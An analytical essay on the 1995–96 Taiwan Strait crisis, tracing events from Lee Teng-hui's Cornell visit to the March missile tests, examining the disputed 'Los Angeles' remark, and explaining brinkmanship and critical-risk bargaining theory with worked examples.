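# Resolve against capability in the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis, and what it implies for AI rivalry

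## The 1995–96 crisis, and what resolve and capability mean

The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis, also called the Third Taiwan Strait Crisis, was a confrontation between China, Taiwan and the United States that lasted from July 1995 to March 1996. China fired ballistic missiles into the sea near Taiwan and held military exercises on its own side of the strait. The United States at first responded with mild statements, then sent two aircraft carrier groups to the region in March 1996. No side fired on another, and the crisis ended when Taiwan held its first direct presidential election on 23 March.

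The crisis interests students of bargaining because the two main opponents were so unequal. The United States had a much stronger navy and air force and many times more nuclear warheads. But China had, or believed it had, more to lose. A Chinese officer told an American visitor that Washington cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Some people have concluded that a weaker state can get its way against a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. If they are right, a government that has fallen behind a rival in artificial intelligence, and fears for its survival, might hope to make up in determination what it lacks in technology. To judge whether the crisis supports that hope, we first need to know what happened.

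### The one-China policy

After the Chinese civil war, the Communists governed the mainland as the People's Republic of China, while the defeated Nationalists governed Taiwan and kept the older name, the Republic of China. Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China, that the People's Republic is China's only lawful government, and that the island must one day unify with the mainland. The American one-China policy is vaguer. Since 1979 the United States has had official relations only with Beijing, and it "acknowledges" Beijing's position on Taiwan without endorsing it. It keeps unofficial relations with Taiwan under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. The American Institute in Taiwan does the work of an embassy, and in the 1990s Taiwan's envoy in Washington met State Department officials in hotels and restaurants. The United States also sells Taiwan weapons. Under the Act, it would regard any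 attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means as a matter of "grave concern", which is a warning but not a promise to fight.

The arrangement let all three governments live with a dispute none of them could settle, as long as each believed the others would not try to change the arrangement. By 1995 Beijing had begun to doubt this. In 1992 the United States had sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and in 1994 it had relaxed its rules for dealing with Taiwanese officials. Taiwan was becoming a democracy, and its president, Lee Teng-hui, wanted it to have a seat at the United Nations. Beijing saw all of this as a drift towards independence, with American help.

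### From Cornell to the first missiles

Lee wanted to attend a reunion at Cornell University, where he had been a graduate student. In April 1995 the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told his Chinese counterpart, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Lee would be "inconsistent" with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. But an institute funded by Lee's Nationalist Party had hired a Washington lobbying firm on a $4.5 million contract, and Congress took up Lee's cause. The Senate voted 97 to 1 for the visit. On 22 May President Bill Clinton gave way and let Lee in. Ross (2000) points out in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* that Lee technically received permission to enter, not a visa. At Cornell in June, Lee gave a strongly political speech in which he repeatedly referred to the "Republic of China on Taiwan".

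Qian had received an assurance, and the president overturned it within weeks. China cancelled official visits, called its ambassador home and suspended its talks with Taiwan. Its leaders also asked the armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for military options. They chose a missile exercise, which was not the most aggressive of the options they had, according to a declassified intelligence report cited in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders, 2022). That study, written for the US National Defense University, is based partly on interviews with American and Taiwanese officials.

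On 18 July China announced that it was closing an area of sea north of Taiwan for tests. It then fired six DF-15s, ballistic missiles with a range of 600 kilometres. In every account the missiles came down well away from land, but the dates and distances differ slightly. Scobell (1999), in *Show of Force*, reports two launches a day on 21, 22 and 23 July and puts the target some 90 miles from Taiwan. Gunness and Saunders spread the launches over 21 to 24 July and put the target 80 miles away, while Ross puts it about 100 miles away.

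Washington responded quietly. A spokesman said that such tests did not contribute to peace and stability in the area. On 1 August Christopher gave Qian a letter in which Clinton restated existing policy, and he added that any future visits by Taiwan's leaders would be personal, unofficial and rare. China had asked for an end to the visits and a fourth joint communiqué with the United States, following the three issued between 1972 and 1982, but it got neither.

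### The exercises of August to November

From 15 to 25 August, Chinese ships and aircraft held live-fire exercises off Fujian, the province that faces Taiwan. Gunness and Saunders count at least 59 ships and 192 flights. Diplomacy continued meanwhile, and on 24 October Clinton met the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, in New York. Gunness and Saunders remark that if China had stopped there, people might remember the crisis as having ended with that meeting.

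Instead China turned to Taiwan's voters. It had been practising landings in the Yellow Sea since September. In November, shortly before Taiwan's legislative elections of 2 December, some 17,000 troops took part in a mock landing on Dongshan Island, south of the strait. This time Beijing openly named Taiwan's independence movement as the target. Lee's party won only 46 percent of the vote and barely kept its majority, while a new party that leaned towards unification did well. Chinese leaders appear to have credited the exercises for this result, but it hardly proves them right, since the main pro-independence party, the Democratic Progressive Party, also gained seats.

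The United States again said almost nothing in public. On 19 December the carrier *Nimitz* passed through the Taiwan Strait, the first American carrier to do so since 1979. Officials whom Ross interviewed said this was a detour around bad weather rather than a warning, and they believed that Beijing did not know of it at the time.

### March 1996

In January Jiang ordered large exercises to coincide with Taiwan's presidential election, and by February more than 100,000 troops had gathered in Fujian. American officials warned China against provocation. Early on 8 March (still 7 March in Washington), the PLA fired three more DF-15s, which Ross calls by their export name, M-9. Two landed near the southern port of Kaohsiung and one near Keelung, in the north. China fired a fourth towards Kaohsiung on 13 March. These missiles landed much closer to Taiwan than those fired in July. Scobell puts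 the aiming points about 30 miles from Keelung and 47 from Kaohsiung, while Ross puts one target area barely 20 miles from Keelung. Chinese policy analysts told Ross that their leaders chose zones this close because they believed tests farther out would impress no one.

A senior Chinese diplomat, Liu Huaqiu, was in Washington while China was firing missiles, and he assured the Americans that China did not mean to attack. American intelligence analysts had already concluded the same. Clinton nonetheless sent two aircraft carrier groups, chiefly to show that the United States would not ignore such pressure on Taiwan. The *Independence* took up a position east of the island. The *Nimitz* sailed from the Persian Gulf at a deliberate pace and got no closer than the waters near the Philippines. Neither ship entered the strait. Scobell reports that Beijing had thought one group might come and was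 surprised by the second.

China continued its exercises after the American announcement. It fired its fourth missile, began live-fire exercises on 12 March, and held a landing exercise from 18 to 25 March. The PLA had assembled about 150,000 troops for these manoeuvres, though bad weather reduced the last part to small rehearsals. China did, however, leave out two of its planned missile tests. Ross thinks these would have been the most provocative, because the missiles would have flown over Taiwan to land east of it. (Scobell writes that at least one of the missiles fired in March did pass over the outskirts of Taipei.) Ross allows that Chinese leaders may have thought the earlier launches had achieved their purpose, or that the carriers may have made them careful. Which explanation is right matters a good deal to any verdict on who prevailed.

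Lee won easily on 23 March. Ross gives him 52 percent of the vote. Gunness and Saunders give him 54 percent, with 21 percent for Peng Ming-min of the Democratic Progressive Party and 15 percent for Lin Yang-kang, the candidate closest to Beijing's wishes. Many observers thought that China's abuse of Lee had helped him. His victory alone does not show that the missiles failed, because Beijing had expected him to win and had also hoped to deter support for independence and make him more cautious in office. The Chinese troops returned to their barracks.

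### The balance of forces

Short of war, China could strike Taiwan with missiles, fire them near its ports, or mount limited air attacks. American analysts thought it could also seize, overnight, one of the small islands that Taiwan holds off the mainland coast. But China could not invade or blockade Taiwan itself. William Perry, the American secretary of defence, said publicly that attacking Taiwan would be "a dumb thing" for China to do, since it lacked the means to invade and could only harass the island. Taiwan's intelligence services agreed. So, it seems, did the PLA, whose officers told Jiang frankly what their forces could not do. They all knew that a war across the strait would bring heavy losses and would probably fail, especially since the United States was likely to join it.

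The gap was even wider at sea. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* (2021), the US Navy in 1996 could place a carrier 100 miles from Taiwan without worrying much about its safety. China has since built the missiles, ships and aircraft to make that dangerous, partly because of what happened in March 1996. China's weakness during the crisis is therefore a poor guide to its military strength today.

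The nuclear figures are also lopsided, though less complete. Strategic warheads are those meant for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapon Disarmament* (1995) counts 7,600 of them in the US operational stockpile on 1 August 1995, in the first weeks of the crisis. *US strategic nuclear forces, end of 1996*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives about 7,150 for the end of 1996 and almost 8,000 for a year earlier. These counts differ slightly, but the difference is trivial compared with the American lead over China. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) estimates that China had made 200 to 300 warheads in total by 2010 and used about 50 of them in tests, which leaves at most 250. The American advantage in warheads in 1996 was therefore roughly thirty to one or more.

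Most of China's warheads could not have reached the American mainland. The missile that could was the DF-5A, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists as first deployed in 1981, with a range of more than 12,000 kilometres and a single warhead of four to five megatons. The number ready for use in 1996 is uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted about 50 Chinese missiles able to reach the continental United States in 2010, after China had added newer types, so the number during the crisis was probably well below that. With any number in that range, China could not have matched an American nuclear attack, but a handful of its missiles, if they got through, could still have destroyed several American cities.

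### Capability, stakes and resolve

*Capability* means the forces or technology that a state could use, whether or not it is willing to. The US Navy was no weaker in July 1995, when Washington responded with only a sentence about peace and stability, than in March 1996, when it sent the carriers. China's leaders, by contrast, showed in March that they were willing to use some force, but they lacked the capability to land an army on Taiwan.

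A government's *stakes* are how much worse it would be for that government to give in than to get its way. For Beijing, giving in meant accepting what its leaders saw as the gradual loss of Chinese territory, at a time when Jiang was politically weak and under pressure from hardliners in the party and the army. Washington's stakes were small at first. Ross describes Taiwan's legal status as "peripheral" to American security. But once missiles were falling near Taiwan's harbours, American officials thought that doing nothing would shake the trust of every ally in Asia. American stakes had risen between July and March, although the question of Taiwan's status had not changed. An opponent's moves may therefore raise a government's stakes during a crisis.

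*Resolve* is how much loss or risk a government will accept before it gives in. It depends on stakes, but much writing about Taiwan confuses the two. A government may care intensely about something and still refuse to run much risk, because its leaders are cautious, or divided, or expect to lose. China's leaders in 1995 cared about Taiwan as much as about anything in foreign policy, yet they chose to fire only into empty water. Capability also matters, because the weaker side must usually expect to suffer more if things go wrong, and so needs more resolve to take the same step.

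The *balance of resolve* refers to which opponent would accept greater losses or risks over the matter in dispute. Chinese leaders thought it favoured China. Gunness and Saunders suggest that this belief, which was widespread in the PLA, may have led those leaders to misjudge how Washington would respond. Governments cannot observe resolve directly, so they infer it from what the other side does, and in the autumn of 1995 the Americans had done very little. Scobell thinks the mild American reaction to the first missiles led Beijing to expect a token response at most.

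Even the events of March are a weak test of resolve, because neither side came near the limit of what it would bear. China fired its fourth missile when the carriers were already on the way, but this was less bold than it looks. The launch was part of a programme that China had already announced, and China had told Washington that it would not attack, which Washington believed.

### Deterrence and compellence

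*Deterrence* is a threat meant to stop an opponent from starting something. The clearest example is the carriers, which Washington sent to discourage any further use of force. *Compellence*, or coercive diplomacy, is a threat or a limited use of force meant to make an opponent stop or reverse something it is already doing. China was using its missiles to try to make the United States return to its earlier policy on Taiwan and to make Lee give up his campaign for international standing. The political scientist Alexander George, whom Scobell quotes, held that such a strategy targets the enemy's will rather than its forces, and requires "just enough force" to show that one is serious and could do more.

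In practice, compellence and deterrence overlap. Ross treats the Chinese exercises as compellence, because China kept up the pressure until it got a change of policy. Scobell says the general aim of the same missiles was to deter Taiwan from pursuing independence. Both descriptions fit, but the choice between them affects how one judges whether the exercises worked. Successful compellence produces a visible result, such as a changed policy or a cancelled visit. Successful deterrence is harder to identify, because the opponent's inaction could also mean that it never intended to act. Taiwan did not declare independence in 1996, and China did not attack it. Each side can claim to have deterred the other, and it is very hard to show that either claim is false.

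This is one reason people still disagree about the outcome. On one reading, China prevailed because it cared more, and its missiles pushed Washington back towards a stricter one-China policy. On the opposite reading, American military power decided the outcome, since China could not counter the carriers, take Taiwan or keep Lee from winning the election. Ross holds that both sides won, because China wanted a change in American policy, the United States wanted to protect its reputation, and these goals were compatible.

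## What a Chinese officer said about Los Angeles, and what it threatened

People who think China prevailed because it cared more about Taiwan often quote the remark about Los Angeles. It seems to sum up their argument that Americans would not risk one of their own cities for Taiwan. But several versions of the remark are in circulation, and while most present it as a Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons, in the fullest one a Chinese official was explaining why China no longer had to fear American nuclear threats.

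### How the remark became public

Chas Freeman, the American who heard the remark, was a diplomat who spoke Chinese and had been an assistant secretary of defence until 1994. *Ambassador Chas W. Freeman, Jr* (Freeman, 1998), an oral history, describes his trip to Beijing in November 1993 to reopen the military contacts that Washington had frozen after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. He met the defence minister and senior members of the commission that runs the armed forces, and he had known many of the people he talked to for years. Chinese officers could speak frankly to him and expect him to pass on what they said.

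Freeman visited China again after he left the government. On 4 January 1996, back in Washington, he told Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, that the PLA had prepared plans to fire one conventional missile a day at Taiwan for 30 days. Lake had invited China specialists from outside the government to the meeting, and some of them later described it to Patrick Tyler of the *New York Times*. They said Freeman had quoted a Chinese official as saying that China could use force against Taiwan without fear of American intervention, because American leaders "care more about Los Angeles than they do about Taiwan". Freeman called this an indirect threat to use nuclear weapons against the United States.

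Tyler's article appeared on 24 January. A week later, Senator Simon put it into the Congressional Record, along with the newspaper's editorial, in *China Threatens Taiwan* (Simon, 1996). By then the sentence had passed from the Chinese official to Freeman, from Freeman to the specialists, and from some of them to Tyler. When Tyler telephoned, Freeman confirmed the gist of what he had told the meeting. He added that senior Chinese had told him their country would sacrifice "millions of men" and "entire cities" for national unity, and that they doubted the United States would do the same. He also thought some people in Beijing might try nuclear blackmail to keep the Americans out.

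None of these accounts dates the original conversation. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Missile Diplomacy*, published during the March exercises, puts Freeman's trip in early 1996, but that leaves only three days before he briefed Lake, so late 1995 is more likely. Taiwan Insight's *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2019) presents the remark as a warning against an American reaction to the missile launches of March 1996. That cannot be right, because Freeman had repeated the remark in Washington two months earlier. The error makes the carriers look like an immediate answer to a nuclear threat.

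### Who said it, and in what words

Tyler did not name the speaker or say that he was a soldier. By September 1996 the Los Angeles Times (1996) was reporting that a military official in Beijing had reminded an American visitor that Chinese missiles could reach Los Angeles. This version turned a comment about what Americans valued into one about the range of missiles.

The Washington Times (2005) and Richard Halloran in the Taipei Times (2005) both attributed the remark to General Xiong Guangkai, who had been a senior officer on the general staff. The Washington Times described it as an implicit threat to use nuclear arms against Los Angeles if the United States intervened. A later Taipei Times article (2021) credited Xiong with both the remark and a prediction of the missile attacks on Taiwan. The attribution may be correct, but according to Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy,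 Freeman, who heard the remark, never said that the official was Xiong.

The same blog printed a much fuller account from Freeman. He had been in a heated argument with several Chinese, and at the end one of them said that the United States no longer had the "strategic leverage" of the 1950s, when it had threatened nuclear strikes on China. It had been able to make those threats, the man said, because China could not hit back. Now China could, so the Americans would not make them again. He then said the famous sentence, "In the end you care more about Los Angeles than you do about Taipei."

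Tyler's article has "Taiwan" where this account has "Taipei". The difference is minor, although "Taipei" makes the comparison neater by pairing two cities. Freeman may have been translating from Chinese both times. The sentences before the remark are far more important, because they change who is threatening whom.

### A threat, or an answer to threats

Without those sentences, the remark is easy to take as a threat to destroy an American city. On that reading, China would fire a nuclear missile at Los Angeles if American ships and aircraft defended Taiwan against a Chinese attack, and Washington, foreseeing this, would stay out of the war.

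The missing sentences change the sequence. The United States first threatens China with nuclear weapons, or uses them, and China then retaliates. Washington foresees the retaliation and therefore keeps its nuclear weapons out of the dispute, but it can still send aircraft carriers. On this interpretation, China was claiming to have cancelled American nuclear superiority and made no claim about the American advantage at sea.

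The fuller account clearly supports the second interpretation. Each step in it concerns American nuclear threats, and it mentions Chinese missiles only as a response to an American attack ("if you hit us now"). Arms Control Wonk concludes that the statement was meant to deter and was not a threat to bomb Los Angeles, and it blames the other interpretation on "right-wing nuts" who had seized on a misquotation. That is unfair to them because, on Tyler's evidence, Freeman himself was the first to call the remark an indirect nuclear threat. Perhaps the specialists compressed what he told them, or perhaps he later reconsidered his first description. He is the only witness who has spoken, so nobody can check his memory against another account.

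Both accounts could also be partly right. The Chinese speaker began his point with the words "And finally", so he or his colleagues had already made others. Some of these may well have been about whether Americans were willing to fight for Taiwan at all. If so, Tyler's sources reported the general argument correctly and were wrong only in linking it to the sentence about Los Angeles.

That sentence is weaker evidence about the balance of resolve than people usually suppose, because it compares how much Americans care about two things, one of them much closer to home, and leaves out how much China cares. The conclusion that China would hold out longer also requires assuming that the Chinese government would accept losses that Washington would not. Freeman did hear this from senior Chinese, who talked of sacrificing millions of men and entire cities, but it was a separate claim, and an easy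 one to make in conversation.

### American nuclear threats in the 1950s

The Chinese speaker was referring to real events, described most fully here in *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), a history that draws on Chinese and Soviet archives. From the autumn of 1954, the Communists and the Nationalists fought over small Nationalist-held islands near the mainland coast. President Dwight Eisenhower prepared to use nuclear weapons against China if the fighting spread. His military chiefs selected targets and positioned munitions, and he got the consent of Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader. American officials agreed that a nuclear attack would be necessary if Chinese forces seemed about to assault Taiwan or the Pescadores, a group of islands in the strait. Vice President Richard Nixon and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, made public nuclear threats.

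The danger was greatest in the spring of 1955. When fighting broke out again in 1958, Eisenhower withdrew the preparations for nuclear use. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, thought this was the only time since 1945 that the United States "really might have used nuclear weapons", and that nuclear war was more likely then than in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

China had no nuclear weapons until 1964. Its ally, the Soviet Union, had them, but Eisenhower believed he could attack China without much risk of Soviet retaliation. (Records of talks between Chinese and Soviet leaders show he was mistaken.) The Chinese officer was therefore right in 1995 that Washington had felt free to make nuclear threats because it did not expect a nuclear reply.

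The officer was probably wrong to think that American nuclear threats had given Washington much leverage. The archives show that China's leaders had no plan to invade Taiwan in those years, and that they would have suffered a nuclear attack before accepting American demands they found intolerable. Mao Zedong had called the atomic bomb "a paper tiger" in 1946. Truman and then Eisenhower prepared to use it against China during the Korean War, but neither did, which confirmed Mao's opinion. American officials nevertheless believed that their threats had prevented an invasion of Taiwan, and that belief shaped American nuclear policy for decades.

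This bears on the larger question about resolve because in the 1950s China had no means of its own to retaliate and still did not give way. The evidence is limited, though, to what Chinese leaders told each other and their allies they would endure, since the United States never dropped an atomic bomb on China.

### The ability to hit back

When the Chinese speaker said "we can hit back", he was claiming what strategists call a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This requires some of a country's weapons to survive the attack and reach their targets, but the country does not need nearly as many weapons as its enemy. Blair (2005) writes that Mao thought a handful of bombs would deter the United States or the Soviet Union if China could deliver them reliably, and that this kept the Chinese programme small while the other two built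 enormous arsenals.

Mao's other decision was to pledge that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, a promise it has made since its first nuclear test in 1964. The pledge suits a small force, because a country with a few dozen missiles cannot disarm one with thousands of warheads, and firing first would invite the attack it hoped to avoid. The threat of retaliation with those missiles can still give the stronger country a reason not to attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, lists fear of nuclear blackmail among China's reasons for wanting the bomb and says the Chinese arsenal was rudimentary for decades.

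By 1995 China had a small number of missiles that could reach Los Angeles. It is less clear that any would have survived an American surprise attack. But an American president considering nuclear threats over Taiwan would have had to be almost certain of destroying every one. The Chinese officer needed Americans only to doubt that they could, and he had good grounds for thinking they did.

The remark is much harder to believe as a threat to fire first. China would have had to break its pledge not to do so, which it had maintained for three decades, and destroy an American city because American ships had come to Taiwan's aid, knowing that the United States could answer with thousands of warheads. A Chinese officer may still have hinted at it, since people make threats they would not carry out. The pledge also might not hold in a war. Freeman, in *Thinking about War with China*, calls it a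 significant barrier but finds it easy to imagine China breaching it under the pressure of events. His example is an American attack on bases where China keeps nuclear and conventional weapons together. Beijing might see this as an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, whatever the Americans intended.

### What effect the remark had

The Clinton administration did not appear frightened. A senior official told Tyler there was no "credible evidence" that China was considering an attack on Taiwan, and added that Taiwan had "some teeth of its own". Some specialists at Lake's meeting wondered whether Freeman was being alarmist. The *New York Times* wrote that the Chinese warnings might be "nine-tenths diplomatic bluff", though it urged Washington to reject them vigorously.

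Outside the administration, the story produced demands for a tougher policy. On the day it appeared, Senator Pressler told the Senate that China was trying to intimidate Clinton and test American resolve. He blamed strategic ambiguity, the policy of refusing to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and wanted a plain statement of support for the island. On 12 March the Congressional Record (1996) carried an editorial that described the dollar rising and falling on rumours and denials of Chinese war plans after Freeman's warning became public. Its writer wanted Clinton to consider sending a carrier, and to tell Beijing that even a hint of an attack on the United States would have horrible consequences. Most of this alarm was about the plan for 30 days of missiles, so it is hard to tell how much the sentence about Los Angeles added.

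Chinese leaders were probably also less sure of American inaction than Tyler's version of the remark implies. In December 1995, according to Taiwan Insight, Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defence, what Washington would do if China attacked Taiwan, which suggests they were not certain of the answer. Nye replied, "We don't know and you don't know," and said that it would depend on the circumstances. He later explained that he had not wanted to repeat the mistake American officials made before the Korean War, when they indicated that they would not defend South Korea.

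The two carrier groups set out in March, about two months after Freeman had briefed Lake and less than seven weeks after Tyler's article. If the remark was a threat to destroy Los Angeles should the United States intervene, it did not keep the US Navy away. Nor did the milder claim in Tyler's article that China could act without fear of intervention. The deployment shows little about how either country would have acted in a real war over Taiwan, because the carriers kept out of the strait and Washington had already concluded that China would not attack. Still, it makes the remark poor proof that Chinese missiles paralysed American policy.

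In Freeman's fuller account, the Chinese officer predicted that Americans would not make nuclear threats as they had in the 1950s. Sending carriers with conventional weapons does not contradict that prediction, and no American leader is known to have threatened China with nuclear weapons in March 1996. This only weakly confirms the prediction, because Washington's advantage at sea was so large that it had no need for nuclear threats, and it might not have made any even if China had had no nuclear weapons.

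The Chinese armed forces' actions after the crisis also suggest that they did not rely on the threat to Los Angeles to keep the United States out. Freeman's *Preventing War in the Taiwan Strait* (1998) reports that they began a decade-long effort to acquire the means to overwhelm Taiwan's defences. They expected an order to invade if Taiwan could not be dissuaded from separation, despite the risk of a conflict with the United States. They would not have needed to accept that risk if they had believed that a few nuclear missiles removed it.

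### Zhu Chenghu's statement of 2005

In July 2005 another Chinese officer, Major General Zhu Chenghu, said openly what many people believed Xiong had implied. He told foreign correspondents at a briefing arranged by the Chinese Foreign Ministry that if the Americans aimed missiles and guided weapons at targets on Chinese territory, "I think we will have to respond with nuclear weapons." He said China would prepare itself to lose every city east of Xian, an area that includes most of its large cities, and the Americans would have to expect the destruction of "hundreds" of theirs. Halloran reports that Zhu acknowledged China would have to use nuclear weapons because it lacked the conventional forces to take on the United States.

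Zhu was talking about using nuclear weapons first, in reply to a conventional attack, whereas Freeman's official had spoken of China hitting back after the United States had hit it. The Washington Times and Halloran treated the two statements as roughly the same threat, which has probably helped to establish the more alarming interpretation of what Freeman's official said. Zhu was also threatening more than China could do. Arms Control Wonk's *China and "No First Use"* points out that China did not deploy hundreds of warheads on missiles that could reach the United States.

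The State Department called Zhu's remarks "highly irresponsible". The Los Angeles Times' *A War With U.S. Would Be Nuclear, General Says* reported that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman in Beijing noted that Zhu had said he was not speaking for the government, which was hardly a strong rebuke. Halloran suspected a ploy, arguing that no serving Chinese officer makes policy statements without permission from above. A former commander of American forces in the Pacific told the *Washington Post* that the Chinese thought it useful to have "a mad dog in your closet" who might scare an adversary.

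General Jing Zhiyuan, who commanded China's nuclear missile forces, later gave a more authoritative answer. He told the visiting American secretary of defence, Donald Rumsfeld, that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China—No First Use* records that the American officials with Rumsfeld took this as an attempt to limit the damage Zhu had done.

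## How higher stakes can offset weaker forces

A nuclear threat like General Zhu's is hard to believe because carrying it out would destroy the government that made it. Any government has this problem when it makes nuclear threats against an opponent able to retaliate. Strategists began working on the problem in the 1950s, and their answer is also the main theoretical argument that a weaker state can prevail by caring more.

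### Bargaining with a shared risk

Suppose that two hostile countries both have a second-strike capability. Each can do the other far more harm than their dispute is worth, so neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes how Schelling thought they could still gain something from their weapons. A government that would never start a nuclear war deliberately may still do things that make an accidental one more likely, such as putting its missiles on alert or beginning a small war that its commanders may be unable to keep small. Schelling called such moves "threats that leave something to chance". They are believable because the government only has to accept some risk of disaster to carry them out.

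This kind of bargaining is called *brinkmanship*. Each government lets the danger grow, hoping the other will find it intolerable first, and the crisis ends when one of them backs down or events get out of control. The theory does not require governments to be reckless because, as Powell points out, they may hate every increase in the danger and still hate giving in more. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it. They accepted some risk of this anyway and used it to limit what the Soviet Union could do.

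The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* that if both countries can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads do not protect the one that has more of them. The outcome of a crisis then depends on which government will tolerate more danger, and the weaker one may tolerate more if it has more at stake.

The theory applies only if both governments think some outcome would be worse than giving in, and if their actions can make that outcome more likely. In 1996 a nuclear war would certainly have been worse for Beijing and Washington than conceding over Lee's visit or the missile tests. It is less clear that either government's actions made such a war much more likely, since Washington believed China's assurance that it would not attack. We can therefore learn more from the theory about what each government could have risked in a worse crisis than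 about the danger they actually ran.

### The critical risk

We can work out how much danger a government should be willing to accept. Let C be the value to it of conceding, W the value of winning and D the value of disaster, where W is greater than C and C is greater than D. Let p be the probability that holding out leads to disaster. Assume for now that if disaster does not come, the opponent yields. Holding out then brings W with probability 1 − p and D with probability p, so the government should hold out as long as

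(1 − p)W + pD ≥ C.

Collecting the terms in p gives

W − p(W − D) ≥ C,

and therefore

p ≤ (W − C)/(W − D).

The fraction on the right is the government's *critical risk*, the highest probability of disaster at which it still prefers holding out to conceding. The numerator, W − C, is what the government has at stake, and the denominator is the difference between the best outcome and the worst. Powell uses the same formula, with the costs written as positive numbers, and calls the result the state's resolve.

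Suppose a weaker state and a stronger one both have C = 0. The weaker state has much to gain from winning (W = 40) but would suffer greatly in a war (D = −160), so its critical risk is 40/200, or 0.20. The stronger state would suffer less in a war (D = −90) but also has less to gain (W = 10), so its critical risk is 10/100, or 0.10. Once the risk of war passes 10 percent, the stronger state would rather concede, while the weaker state would hold out until 20 percent. The stronger state therefore yields first, even though it would lose less in a war.

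Setting C at zero does not mean that conceding is painless. It only makes conceding the point from which we measure the other two outcomes. An example from Daniel Ellsberg, who introduced the term critical risk in lectures on coercion in 1959, long before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, shows how this works. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, retells it. A woman in a New York bank passed the teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it at him unless he gave her money. Casselman supposes that handing over the money costs the teller 20, that getting acid in the face costs him 100, and that refusing costs him nothing if she does not carry out the threat. If we measure from handing over the money, then W = 20, C = 0 and D = −80. The critical risk is 20/100, or one in five. The teller should pay if he thinks the chance of an attack is higher than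 that. (He did pay, and gave her $3,420.)

Each state's critical risk depends on how its stakes compare with its own losses in a disaster. The weaker state would gain a quarter as much by winning as it would lose in a war, and the stronger state only a ninth as much. If we multiplied all of the stronger state's numbers by ten, its critical risk would still be 0.10. We therefore don't need to compare the weaker state's 40 with the stronger state's 10 and conclude that the weaker state cares four times as much, a claim we couldn't check because nobody knows how to measure the feelings of two governments on one scale.

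The remark about Los Angeles makes this comparison only for the United States, and implies that the American critical risk was low. China's critical risk would also depend on what it stood to lose, which was far more than one city.

Stakes have their greatest effect when a government thinks that conceding would itself be close to a disaster. Suppose the weaker state's leaders come to believe they would fall from power if they gave in, which makes conceding 60 points worse than before. If conceding is now scored as 0, winning is worth 100 and disaster −100, and their critical risk rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Powell therefore expects a small nuclear state to be able to deter the United States from overthrowing its government, because that government would nearly always run more risk to survive than Washington would to remove it. He thinks the balance of resolve is often unclear in disputes over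 anything less than survival.

China's stakes in the 1995–96 crisis are hard to judge. The defence analyst Keith Payne argued in *Post-Cold War Deterrence and a Taiwan Crisis* (China Brief, 2001) that China's leaders would see a Taiwanese declaration of independence as a threat to their survival, and might then fight despite "overwhelming U.S. nuclear superiority". But Taiwan made no such declaration in 1995 or 1996, and giving way over Lee's visit or his election would hardly have been as bad for them as losing the island.

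### Why a clear balance should produce no crisis

If both governments in the example knew all of these numbers, there would be no crisis. The stronger state would know that it was going to give in at 10 percent, so it would do better to give in at once and run no risk. Powell shows that the same holds even if neither government knows the exact figures, as long as both know which is more resolute. A weaker state known to be more resolute would get its way without a crisis, so such cases might be missing from the historical record of crises.

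He compares brinkmanship to an auction in which governments bid with risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both run the risk set by the lower bid. If one government would accept a 20 percent risk of disaster and the other drops out at 10, both have run a 10 percent risk. A government that knows it cannot win should therefore stay out, because the loser runs a risk too. Two governments bid against each other only when each thinks it has a good chance of outlasting the other. As the crisis goes on, each learns that the other is tougher than it had supposed, until one decides the danger is no longer worth it.

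Uncertainty also makes governments more careful than their critical risks suggest. The formula assumes that the opponent yields if disaster does not come. Suppose the stronger state sees only an even chance of this and will otherwise have to concede after running the risk. Holding out is then worth (1 − p) × 5 − 90p, which falls to zero at a risk of about 5 percent, roughly half of the state's critical risk. The difference is larger in Powell's full model, where each government sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A government whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Powell chose his numbers to illustrate the theory rather than estimating them from real crises, so the exact figure means little. But the gap between resolve and risk means that a government that ran very little risk in a past crisis may have had a good deal of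 resolve left.

The same model implies that danger is greatest when the balance of resolve is unclear. An opponent presses ahead against a government that is almost certainly irresolute, which soon gives way, and leaves alone one that is almost certainly very resolute. When the government's resolve is less certain, both sides may expect to win and let the danger rise further than either would have chosen at the start.

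### How superiority can change resolve

In the account so far, the state with weaker forces prevailed because it had more at stake. Kroenig (2013) argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that nuclear superiority works through resolve, whereas scholars had long treated the two as rival explanations of crisis outcomes. A state with a larger or better arsenal has less to lose in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run more risk.

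A superior force might destroy many of the enemy's missiles before launch or intercept some in flight. Suppose this cuts the stronger state's loss in a disaster from −90 to −30 and leaves everything else in the formula unchanged.

| | W | C | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker state | 40 | 0 | −160 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| Stronger state | 10 | 0 | −90 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Stronger state with smaller losses | 10 | 0 | −30 | 10/40 = 0.25 |

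The stronger state can now hold out until the danger reaches 25 percent, so the weaker state, whose limit is 20 percent, yields first even though it has as much at stake as before.

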